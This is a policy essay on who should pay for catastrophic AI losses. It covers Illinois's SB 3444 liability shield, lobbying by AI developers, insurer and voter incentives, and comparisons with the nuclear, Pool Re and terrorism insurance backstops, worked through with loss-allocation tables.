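Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 4 February 2026. The bill was an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). Under the bill, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

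A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify for the shield, a developer had to:

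- publish a protocol for managing these risks, and follow it until it released the model;
- publish a report at the time of release that summarised its safety tests and what it had done about any risks they revealed.

The developer could redact parts of both documents, and could skip them if it expected no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

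Under an ordinary liability cap, a company pays for losses up to a set limit. Under SB 3444's thresholds, a developer whose model enabled an attack that destroyed $900 million of property could have owed the full amount, but if the attack had destroyed $1 billion, the developer could have owed nothing. The bill also created no fund for victims.

It would not have covered every AI disaster. If criminals had directed a model to shut down hospitals across the country, the developer could still have faced lawsuits, because people would have controlled the attack and nobody would have used one of the listed weapons.

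Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, collected objections from legal scholars. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. Munis also reported that nothing in the bill enforced the safety plans. That slightly overstates the problem, because a victim could have argued in court that the developer had not followed its plan. But the developer would have written its own plan, and a victim might have seen only a redacted version.

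Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead supported Senate Bill 3261, which would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Munis adds that developers would be liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

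OpenAI backed away from the bill's liability shield in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (reproduced from the newsletter Transformer in Miller (2026), *It’s just a bill*). Niedermeyer said the company had liked the bill's path toward national standards and had been silent about the shield. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

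An oversight is hard to believe, because the shield was the bill's central provision and OpenAI had initiated the bill. But the part about national standards is plausible, because the bill rewarded developers for making agreements with federal agencies. Whatever its intent, OpenAI decided that defending the shield in public was not worth the trouble.

The senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on it. The rival bill became SB 315, which requires independent auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

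Anthropic opposed the shield but did not necessarily want the strictest rules available. Its draft federal bill leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress and thought it might even make it legally harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Why a shield can be worth more than a backstop

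Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster for which courts would make it pay $20 billion, and suppose it has enough money to pay. Its average loss is $200 million a year. The table compares four arrangements, including two backstops under which the developer pays the first $5 billion and the state pays the other $15 billion.

| Arrangement | Developer's average annual cost | Who pays for the $20 billion disaster |
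|---|---|---|
| No special law | $200 million | The developer |
| Free liability shield | Close to zero | The victims |
| Backstop without a fee | $50 million | The developer and taxpayers |
| Backstop with a fee that matches the risk | $200 million | The developer and the state, which has collected fees |

The fee in the last row is 1% × $15 billion, or $150 million a year, and the developer still expects to lose an average of $50 million on its own share. Its average cost is therefore the same as with no law. It could no longer lose more than $5 billion at once, which may be valuable to a company that wants to reassure investors, but the shield would remove the whole cost without a fee.

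A compulsory backstop is a worse deal for a smaller developer. A company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so its average loss without any law is $100 million a year. A backstop with the same terms and fee would cost it $200 million a year. The company would have good reason to oppose the backstop, even though it would protect the public better.

A shield has drawbacks for developers. A state law might not protect a developer from lawsuits elsewhere, and after a disaster a court could decide that the developer had been reckless. A shield also would not protect customers. If patients injured by an AI agent could not sue its developer, they would have more reason to sue the hospital that used it. A developer that depends on selling to hospitals might therefore prefer a backstop that paid claims against both.

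Some of the shield's critics would also be wary of a backstop. In comments to Politico about copying the nuclear model, quoted in PPC Land (2026), Weil said experts broadly know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such agreement about AI. He said that if the government covered the worst AI losses without comparable regulation, it would be "giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI preferred to make AI companies carry insurance, so that insurers would have to work out the risks.

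Requiring insurance could eventually create a shortage of coverage that leads companies to ask for a backstop. But Weil's objection suggests that many people who want developers to pay for harm would accept public money only as part of a larger regulatory deal, so they would have little common ground with developers who want protection without new obligations.

### What Altman and Friar said

People think OpenAI wants a government guarantee mainly because of two remarks by its executives, which became public on 5 November 2025 and were about different things.

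The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 October for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen noted that the federal government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that the government is more or less the insurer of last resort for anything that becomes large enough, whether or not this is written down. He cited financial crises as an example and expected the same for AI, given its likely economic impact.

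But Altman added that he did not expect the government to write policies as it might for nuclear power. Cowen said he would accept the government as an insurer of last resort but not of first resort, and Altman agreed. He later said he did not want the government "writing our insurance policies."

Altman was predicting ad hoc relief and did not ask for a law. Taken at face value, his remark suggests that OpenAI might not campaign for a backstop, since it expects help anyway. However, he was answering an unexpected question on stage, and he did not say whom the government would rescue. The government might compensate victims without saving the company.

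OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a government "backstop" to help the company borrow to finance its data centres. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* notes that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she answered, "Exactly." She then wrote on LinkedIn that the word had "muddied the point" and that she had meant government and industry both needed to help build industrial capacity.

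Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. The company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, which he considered a separate matter because the government had asked for those factories.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, agreed that technology companies are not like banks, and thought that a technology company's failure usefully spreads its talent around. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all its employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

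Sacks's argument is a good one against guaranteeing a developer's debts. It is less useful after a disaster, because a rival can take over a failed company's customers and engineers but will not pay the people the failed company harmed. The argument also assumes that the fault is in one company's models. If attackers had found a weakness in all five companies' models, no healthy competitor would be ready to take over.

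Albergotti also quotes Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, who thought a backstop was "not as insane as it sounds". Hashim wrote that if politicians describe the AI race with China as a matter of survival, public money seems like the natural endpoint. The nuclear indemnity passed in a similar atmosphere. But the White House described AI as a race throughout 2025 and still rejected a bailout within a day of Friar's remark.

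### Insurers and business customers

The main evidence for how insurers would respond to an AI backstop bill is how their trade bodies have treated other risks. Insurers badly want Congress to renew the terrorism programme, but the American Property Casualty Insurance Association opposed the 2020 pandemic bill and the proposal for a public reinsurer of natural catastrophes. Insurers have generally wanted public help with risks they were finding it hard to stop covering, and resisted schemes that would draw them into covering a risk or create a public competitor.

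Insurers would divide over an AI backstop. Specialists that sell AI policies would gain immediately, because they could offer higher limits if the state took the worst losses. General insurers that have excluded AI would have little to gain. Insurers whose policies don't mention AI might become its strongest supporters if a court ordered them to pay for a widespread failure before they had added exclusions.

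Insurers would also worry about the conditions attached to a backstop. Legislators usually want something for policyholders in return for supporting insurers, such as a duty to offer cover, and they may also want control over prices. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed bills that would let the state reject home and car insurance prices as excessive, even after approving them. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies replied that having politicians set prices would drive competitors out of the market. Those bills did not concern AI, but a public promise to pay AI losses would give officials another reason to examine what insurers charge.

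The trade bodies that spoke for technology companies in Illinois did not ask for a state role in paying losses. They concentrated on limiting liability and regulation:

- Jarrett Catlin of TechNet told the subcommittee in April that differing state laws were hard for smaller companies to follow. He warned that companies might stop operating in Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier".
- Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed a separate bill that would define AI as a product. She said that making the ideas AI produces subject to liability would violate the constitutional right to receive information.
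- Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, called the audit bill "all liability and no standards".

TechNet's warning was a threat to leave, like those that helped win the nuclear indemnity. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 anyway. The two developers most affected had already said they supported the bill, so an exodus seemed unlikely.

Hospitals, banks and retailers that buy AI have different interests from the companies that sell it. An Illinois bill from the Republican senator Sue Rezin would have made companies liable when a chatbot gave wrong or dangerous information that led to physical or financial harm. A retailer could face such a claim over an assistant it had bought. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in Washington, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability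 for the users of advanced models as well as their makers. Such laws would give business customers a reason to want more insurance, and perhaps a backstop if they could not find it. Customers would also have a reason to insist that developers pay first.

The two groups would be on opposite sides over a shield, but they could both support a backstop if it covered claims against each of them. Business policyholders campaigned for a pandemic backstop after suffering losses their insurers would not pay. They would be harder to organise around a loss that has not happened, and hospital lobbyists have many more urgent requests for Congress.

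### The government turns to liability

The administration turned to liability in October 2026, when Bessent and Sacks called for using existing law instead of new rules. Eastland reported that President Trump went further and suggested that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. The Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products days after AI companies signed their voluntary accord with the White House.

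A policy of this kind appeals to an administration that dislikes regulation, because courts deal with harm after it happens and officials do not have to decide in advance how safe a model should be. But it depends on courts being able to determine whether the developer or the user is responsible, and that question was still unsettled.

In November, the task force advised going easier on companies that report cyber incidents, which Eastland called a turnaround. The advice offered developers something in return for disclosure, the kind of exchange that supporters of a backstop hope for, but it left victims free to sue. Lenient treatment costs the government almost nothing, so officials may prefer it to a backstop for as long as companies accept it. A backstop would become a serious option only if companies wanted protection from private lawsuits, which agencies cannot give them.

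Congress was moving toward laws that would allow more of those lawsuits. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and a provision to override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

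The SAFE AI Act combined regulation and liability. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), described civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force.

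None of these proposals was law by early December, and a single Republican sponsor is a weak sign that a bill will pass. Still, the proposals show that legislators from both parties were looking for ways to make developers pay more.

### How stricter liability could create demand for a backstop

A law that makes developers pay more for AI losses could lead to a public backstop. Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test system and does $20 billion of damage to other companies. If the law is unsettled and the developer has only a 25 percent chance of losing in court, its expected bill is $5 billion. Under a law like the SAFE AI draft, the chance might rise to 90 percent and the expected bill to $18 billion. The developer would then have over three times as much to insure, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

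A law that clearly made AI developers liable would also concentrate losses that are now spread out. When an AI agent damages thousands of companies' systems, those companies' own insurers may pay first. Under such a law, the insurers could sue the developer to recover what they had paid. Claims that would have stayed with hundreds of insurers would then fall on one developer. OpenAI's known cover for emerging AI risks, for example, was at most $300 million. Three or four developers facing the same large liability would find it easy to lobby together for a backstop.

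Liability has led governments to create backstops before. Reactor makers in the 1950s and swine flu vaccine makers in 1976 could not buy enough insurance to cover their legal liability.

Stricter liability might have less effect on AI developers, for two reasons. First, insurers dislike not knowing which company will have to pay, so a clear rule can make insurance easier to sell. More private cover would then be available for moderate losses, although this would not solve the shortage of capital for the largest ones. Second, a developer cannot lose more than its assets, so making it liable for a $1 trillion disaster might change its behaviour very little.

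Developers facing stricter liability could also ask Congress to cap it. A cap needs no budget, and it would relieve developers of the same losses as a backstop without charging them a fee, as the Illinois shield would have done. Legislators who had just voted to help victims sue would find a cap hard to accept unless somebody else paid the victims. A compromise might therefore combine strict liability up to a limit, compulsory insurance, and public money for losses above that limit. The politics of stricter liability make such a package more likely than a backstop alone.

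### What voters reward

Politicians have good electoral reasons to wait until after a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which pays for past damage, from preparedness, which is meant to reduce future damage. It also accounted for how severe the disasters were and how each county had voted before.

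Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where disaster relief spending was higher, while preparedness spending had no clear effect on the vote. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage, yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million a year on preparedness.

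The spending in the study was not assigned at random. Presidents may send more relief to places where they expect it to win votes, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The $15 estimate also depends on a small programme, and a much larger one might have prevented less damage per dollar. But evidence from Germany also suggests that voters reward relief. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in flooded areas by about 7 percentage points in that September's election. About a quarter of that gain, they estimated, lasted until the next election in 2005.

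These findings help explain why legislators gain so little from enacting a backstop in advance, because it looks like preparedness to voters. Even when a backstop pays out, the first payments may go to insurers, whereas relief goes to victims and is often publicly linked to an incumbent.

Voters may also dislike anything that appears to favour AI companies. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigned for the Illinois audit law, commissioned a poll asking people in the state whether AI companies should be exempt from liability. Its policy director said 90 percent opposed an exemption. That figure comes from an advocacy group, and few people would favour an exemption for any industry when asked so plainly. Hashim and colleagues also report a Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

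People who oppose an exemption might still support a backstop, because it would compensate victims. A poll that mentioned hospitals and patients might find more support than one that mentioned OpenAI. Much would depend on whether opponents persuaded the public that the law was a bailout. They might try quickly, since Friar's remark set off a national argument about bailouts even though OpenAI had made no formal request.

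### Quiet bills and conspicuous ones

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. People organise to win a large benefit or avoid a large cost, but seldom over a few dollars each. The design of an AI backstop would therefore strongly affect who supports it and who opposes it.

| | A few pay | Many pay a little |
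|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Organised groups fight each other. Example: a backstop for insurers and business customers, with large fees for developers | The beneficiaries lobby and most people do not notice. Example: a free backstop or liability shield for developers |
| **Many benefit a little** | The few resist, and reformers need a scandal or a determined champion. Example: strict liability for developers | No group has much reason to organise, and broad opinion decides. Example: general relief after a disaster that affects everyone |

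Wilson used the term client politics for policies that benefit a few people and spread the cost over many. A free liability shield for AI developers would fit that description. A few developers would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the cost would fall on future victims who don't yet know they will be harmed. A bill like this can pass if nobody draws attention to it. The nuclear indemnity passed in much the same way in 1957, when few members of the House came to hear Holifield call it a subsidy.

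Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines company takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. It finds that corporate managers usually got the rules they wanted when the subject was technical and voters ignored it. Their expertise and access to officials helped them much less once the public became interested.

SB 3444 followed this pattern closely. For two months after Cunningham filed it, the bill moved between committees with little national attention. WIRED reported OpenAI's support on 9 April. By 14 April Cunningham had told Politico it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief", and by the middle of May OpenAI had disowned the liability shield. The burden on future victims had not changed, but organisations such as the Secure AI Project had drawn attention to it, and a rival developer had condemned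 the bill.

The bill might have failed even without the publicity. Illinois has strict technology laws, experts had given the bill little chance, and its committee deadline had already moved once before WIRED's report. It is clearer that OpenAI changed its position only after the press had reported its support.

A federal AI backstop would be hard to keep quiet in 2027 or 2028. Transformer was already calling the 2028 presidential race "the AI election" and expected AI political groups to spend far more on it than they had on the 2026 midterms. Members of both parties were attacking Nvidia's former chief executive at congressional hearings. A standalone bill to protect AI companies would be easy for opponents to attack.

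A bill that draws public attention can still pass if its benefits look broad enough. The terrorism act drew plenty, and its supporters talked more about construction workers and stalled buildings than about insurers' balance sheets. An AI bill would have a better chance if hospitals and small businesses asked for it after an attack that nobody blamed on the developers. Having developers visibly pay into the scheme would also help, although it would give them more reason to oppose the bill.

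The option voters would be least likely to notice is amending the terrorism insurance act, which Congress has to renew before the end of 2027, instead of creating a new AI programme. Congress could adjust the definition of a covered attack to make clear that using AI does not disqualify a claim. Developers would gain little directly, because the act repays insurers only for losses under policies they have sold, and developers have little cover.

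## How the timing of a backstop shapes its design

A government that creates an AI backstop must decide how much private firms pay before it does, what it charges for the coverage, and what victims can still recover. The timing of the law may influence all of these terms. Before a disaster, the industry that wants protection is often the only group following the bill closely, so it can hope for a cheap indemnity and a cap on its liability. After a disaster, legislators want insurance back on sale quickly. They may not take the time to work out a premium, and they may set the law to expire soon so that they can correct it later.

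If the timing of a backstop shapes its design, one that developers win by bargaining would differ greatly from one that a legislature passes in a crisis, and different people would pay for it. Three past backstops allow a first test. The nuclear industry won the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 before any accident, while Pool Re and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 followed attacks.

### What the three schemes originally promised

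| | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Pool Re, 1993 | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private retention | All the liability insurance on the market, $60 million for a large reactor | Roughly the first £100,000 of each claim, then the pool's own funds and a levy on its members | 7 percent of an insurer's relevant premiums in 2003, rising to 15 percent in 2005, plus 10 percent of losses above that |
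| Charge for the public promise | $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of heat output | Premiums, paid into the pool | None in advance, with some recoupment afterwards |
| Cap | $560 million for all claims from one accident | None | $100 billion of insured losses a year |
| Victims' rights | Could sue, but could recover no more than the cap | Unchanged, because the scheme insured property | Lawsuits went to federal courts, and the programme would not pay punitive damages |
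| Safety conditions | A permanent safety committee, published reports and public hearings | None in the act | None |
| Expiry date | August 1967 for new licences, though cover for existing reactors continued | None | End of 2005 |

At the full rate, a reactor that produced 600,000 kilowatts of heat, roughly the size of the one at Dresden, would have owed a nuclear fee of $18,000 a year for up to $500 million of public cover. Private insurers had quoted Dresden $250,000 a year for the layer below, which was worth at most $60 million. Per dollar of cover, the public layer cost less than 1 percent as much. Some of that difference was justified because fewer accidents would be large enough to reach the upper layer, but nobody had worked out how much.

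The terrorism act charged insurers nothing in advance for the federal backstop, although they could charge their customers for terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding captives, earned about $64.1 billion from this cover between 2003 and 2025. None of that money paid for the backstop, but insurers did need income of their own because they would have had to bear a large share of the losses from any attack.

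British businesses paid premiums from the start. The premiums went mainly to Pool Re rather than to the government, but they built up a fund that would cover losses from another bombing before taxpayers had to. The government has never had to pay a claim.

### Where the pattern fails

The nuclear and terrorism acts fit the hypothesis well. Pool Re does not, because it was created in a crisis but charged premiums and had no expiry date.

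Other crisis laws also suggest that Pool Re is closer to the norm. The riot reinsurance programme of 1968, Florida's hurricane fund and the Australian terrorism pool all charged insurers premiums. The terrorism act did not, probably more because of circumstances in Washington in 2002 than because it was a response to a crisis.

Congress took fourteen months to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which was enough time to set a premium. Insurers had proposed a pool like Britain's, but the proposal failed partly because officials feared the pool would become permanent. Congress deliberately chose a temporary programme instead, out of the same fear.

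The hypothesis fits better with bargains that an industry strikes before a loss. Reactor owners paid very little for their indemnity, and the swine flu vaccine makers and rocket companies paid no fee at all. All of them had something the government wanted and could threaten to withhold it. Insurers in a crisis have less leverage on price, because their customers are already asking for cover and will pay for it. A government can then take part of a premium that businesses expect to pay anyway.

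Liability caps are less typical of early bargains. The nuclear act limited what victims could recover, but the vaccine law let people who were injured sue the United States instead of the manufacturer. Rocket companies remained responsible for losses above the government's layer of coverage.

Early bargains also included conditions that the crisis laws lacked. Senator Anderson used a year's delay to add safety rules to the nuclear bill, and the vaccine makers had to give up their profit. A government that acts early may charge too little for a backstop but still obtain other concessions, though only if it has time to ask for them and the industry wants the deal badly enough to agree.

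### Other influences on the terms

Some features of a backstop that look like judgments about insurance come from budget rules. Congress estimates the cost of a bill over fixed periods, usually five and ten years, so money collected within those periods makes the bill look cheaper. The terrorism act therefore sets deadlines for recoupment. Both renewal bills that Congress considered in 2026 would move these deadlines. For an attack in 2030, the Treasury would have to collect 35 percent of what it was owed by 30 September 2031 and the rest by 30 September 2036. Those dates are the ends of the five-year and ten-year budget periods for a bill passed in 2026, and are unrelated to how fast businesses could afford to repay the money after an attack.

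The same rules could shape an AI backstop. Legislators could avoid an upfront fee by promising to recover the money later, and the bill might still appear to cost very little. But they would have to decide whom to charge later. Under the terrorism act, a surcharge falls on every eligible commercial policy, even if its holder never bought terrorism cover. A similar AI law could make a bakery that does not use AI help pay for losses caused by the failure of a model sold to hospitals.

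The design also depends on who writes the terms. The British act of 1993 is very short and lets a minister agree to reinsure terrorism losses, while the detailed terms are in contracts between the government and Pool Re. This gave officials and insurers most of the control over the design and made later changes easier. In 2015, for example, the Treasury began taking about half of Pool Re's premium income as payment for its guarantee, without a new act. The American terms are in the statute, so changing the deductible or introducing a fee requires an act of Congress.

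Much of an AI loss would probably consist of legal claims, so a law creating an AI backstop would have to address victims' legal rights whether it passed before or after a disaster. The nuclear act also paid legal claims, and it had to address those rights too. With Pool Re, Parliament didn't need to decide who could sue whom, because the scheme repaid insurers for their customers' own losses.

Trout and colleagues describe several ways to do so. A law could make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It could also make one party exclusively liable. If an AI agent injured patients in many hospitals, for instance, the patients could sue only the developer, which could still recover money from a hospital under its contract. Insurers would then know before any loss whose policy had to pay. Scholars disagree about whether to limit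 punitive damages. Limits would make liability easier to insure, but Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois shield, wants courts to award punitive damages more often, so that a company whose model nearly causes a catastrophe pays for the risk it took.

### Who would pay for a $60 billion AI loss

The terms matter most when a loss is large. Suppose that attackers use AI to damage thousands of businesses, causing $60 billion of losses in a single year. The table below divides the bill under four sets of rules, with the terrorism act taking two columns because its result depends on which insurers are hit. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

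- Somebody would be legally responsible for the whole $60 billion, or would have insured it.
- For the 1957 terms, the dollar amounts are 12 times the original ones, roughly in line with inflation.
- For the terrorism act, the Treasury certifies the attack, eligible policies cover all the losses, and insurers recover nothing from the developer. Insurers' relevant premiums are $327.0 billion a year, the figure for 2025.
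- For today's nuclear rules, the AI industry as a whole owes as much as the nuclear industry would. The amounts are the approximate ones that Trout and colleagues give.
- Trout and colleagues propose layers for AI but do not set their sizes. The last column assumes $2 billion from insurers, $1 billion from catastrophe bonds, $17 billion from a mutual of AI developers and the rest from the government.

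| Who pays, in billions of dollars | 1957 nuclear terms | Terrorism act today, loss spread evenly | Terrorism act today, loss concentrated | Today's nuclear layers | Layers from Trout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers and bond investors | 0.7 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| AI developers together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Government | 6.0 | 0 | 32.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Victims, unless Congress votes them help | 53.3 | 0 | 0 | 46.5 | 0 |

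Under the 1957 terms, the cap would protect the developer completely. The government would pay only $6 billion because victims would bear almost nine-tenths of the loss.

The terrorism act gives a more surprising result. Each insurer has to pay losses worth 20 percent of its relevant premiums before the government contributes. If the $60 billion were spread across all insurers in proportion to their premiums, each would lose

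$60 billion ÷ $327 billion = 18.3 percent of its premiums

Every insurer would still be below its deductible, so the government would pay nothing. If the whole loss instead fell on insurers with $100 billion of the premiums, their deductibles would total $20 billion, leaving $40 billion above them. The government would pay 80 percent of that, or $32 billion, and the insurers would pay the remaining $8 billion.

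The Treasury would then have to recover much of its money. If insurers pay less than a benchmark, which the Treasury set at $58.7 billion for 2026, it must collect 140 percent of the shortfall through surcharges:

140% × ($58.7 billion − $28 billion) = about $43 billion

This is $11 billion more than the government would have paid out. If the Treasury had three years to collect the full amount, commercial premiums would rise by about 4 percent. For a loss of $60 billion, the programme would therefore work more like a loan that all commercial policyholders had to repay than the straight subsidy that Trout and colleagues call it. They also cite evidence that it has made firms less careful. The programme would subsidise larger losses. If an attack cost $100 billion and hit all insurers evenly, they would pay about $72 billion, which is above the benchmark, and the Treasury could choose not to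 recover its $28 billion.

Captives make the distribution more uneven. In the Treasury's hypothetical attack on data centres in Ashburn, captives would receive about 46 percent of the federal money, although they collect 5 percent of the premiums. A captive that collects few premiums has a small deductible, but it may insure its owner against a very large loss. If an AI developer set up a captive in the United States that wrote eligible policies, the developer might get federal help after a terrorist attack while keeping much less of the loss than a large insurer would.

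The federal payment also depends on what the policies cover. If AI exclusions meant that only $20 billion of the $60 billion in losses was insured, the government would calculate its payment from the $20 billion, and businesses and victims would bear the other $40 billion.

Today's nuclear rules are the ones most often recommended as a model for AI. Trout and colleagues describe three layers, with about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry and the remainder from the government. For large commercial reactors, however, the law no longer commits the government to pay a fixed share. It caps the operators' liability at the sum of the first two layers and provides that Congress will take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public for anything above that. Congress might well approve the whole $46.5 billion, but it would not have to, so the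 government's entry in the table is zero.

The second layer would also be hard to copy. Inflation adjustments in 2023 raised it to nearly $16 billion, with operators owing up to $166 million for each of roughly 95 reactors after an accident. If Congress applied the same charge to each of three AI developers, it would raise only about $500 million. To raise $13 billion, each developer would have to owe more than $4 billion.

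The layers that Trout and colleagues propose would protect victims best, at least with the amounts assumed here, but they would also cost the government the most. A larger mutual would reduce the government's share, but because so few developers would split the cost, it would also make one member's bankruptcy more likely to bankrupt the others.

### How the public share has shrunk

None of the three schemes kept its original terms. In the 1960s Congress extended the nuclear act by ten years and decided that the federal indemnity should shrink as private insurance grew. It also required reactor owners to give up some legal defences after a serious accident, which made it easier for victims to win their cases.

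The largest change came in December 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Congress made every owner of a large reactor promise up to $5 million per reactor towards the cost of an accident at any plant in the country. As utilities built more reactors, these promises replaced the government's. By November 1982 there were 80 reactors and $160 million of private insurance for each plant, so the money available was

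80 × $5 million + $160 million = $560 million

That was the original cap, and the federal indemnity for large reactors fell to zero.

The 1975 law is evidence against the idea that only a disaster can make a generous scheme stricter. A fire that March at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables that operators needed to control the reactors, but it released no harmful radiation. Congress had also passed an earlier version of the law in 1974, before the fire, which President Ford vetoed. The industry's growth better explains the change. Owners could not have raised much money by insuring one another when there were only a few reactors, but once there were dozens, they could replace the government as the backstop.

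Disasters may have mattered more in 1988, after Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl. Congress raised each reactor's maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million and linked it to inflation. Victims could now recover about $7 billion in total, roughly ten times as much as before. The extra money came from the industry, and Congress left the government's promise for losses above the cap as vague as before.

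The terrorism act became stricter too, mostly through renewals.

| | 2003 | 2007 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's deductible, as a share of relevant premiums | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Total losses needed before the government pays | No minimum beyond certification | $100 million | $200 million |

The government would pay about $33.4 billion of the same $60 billion loss under the 2003 terms and nothing under the 2026 terms, assuming the loss is spread evenly and premiums are the same $327 billion. Under the 2003 terms, the deductibles would total $22.9 billion, and the government would pay 90 percent of the remaining $37.1 billion.

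Part of the change happened without a vote because the deductible is a percentage of premiums, so it rises when businesses buy more insurance or pay more for it. Relevant premiums grew from $291.4 billion in 2023 to $327.0 billion in 2025, which added about $7 billion to the industry's combined deductibles. Inflation can erode a fixed sum. Under the nuclear act, the cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1982 while consumer prices more than tripled, so victims' protection lost most of its value.

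Given these histories, it is less important for an AI backstop to start with the right terms, because a free or generous scheme could become stricter as the market developed. But if AI never has more than a few large developers, they may be unable to take over from the government the way reactor owners did, and the government could end up covering the top layer of losses indefinitely.

### The terrorism renewal of 2026

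The terrorism act has also become harder to change. Congress renewed it in 2019 without altering how the government and insurers share losses. In 2026 a member of the House Financial Services Committee proposed an amendment to renew it for five years instead of seven, lower the federal share from 80 to 70 percent, and raise the minimum loss to $250 million. The amendment also called for a study of an annual fee for insurers, which Congress had not included when it passed the act in 2002. The committee rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 2, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

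That is some evidence that a backstop's original design matters for decades. A government that charges for the backstop from the start can argue about the rate later, as the British Treasury did, but if it charges nothing, insurers and policyholders will treat any later fee as a new cost.

Both chambers then approved renewals easily. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate Banking Committee approved a different version by 24 votes to 0 in September, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 28 September, so Congress still had to agree on a single text (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The next day, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end* (Recamara, 2026) reported that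 insurers wanted this done by December.

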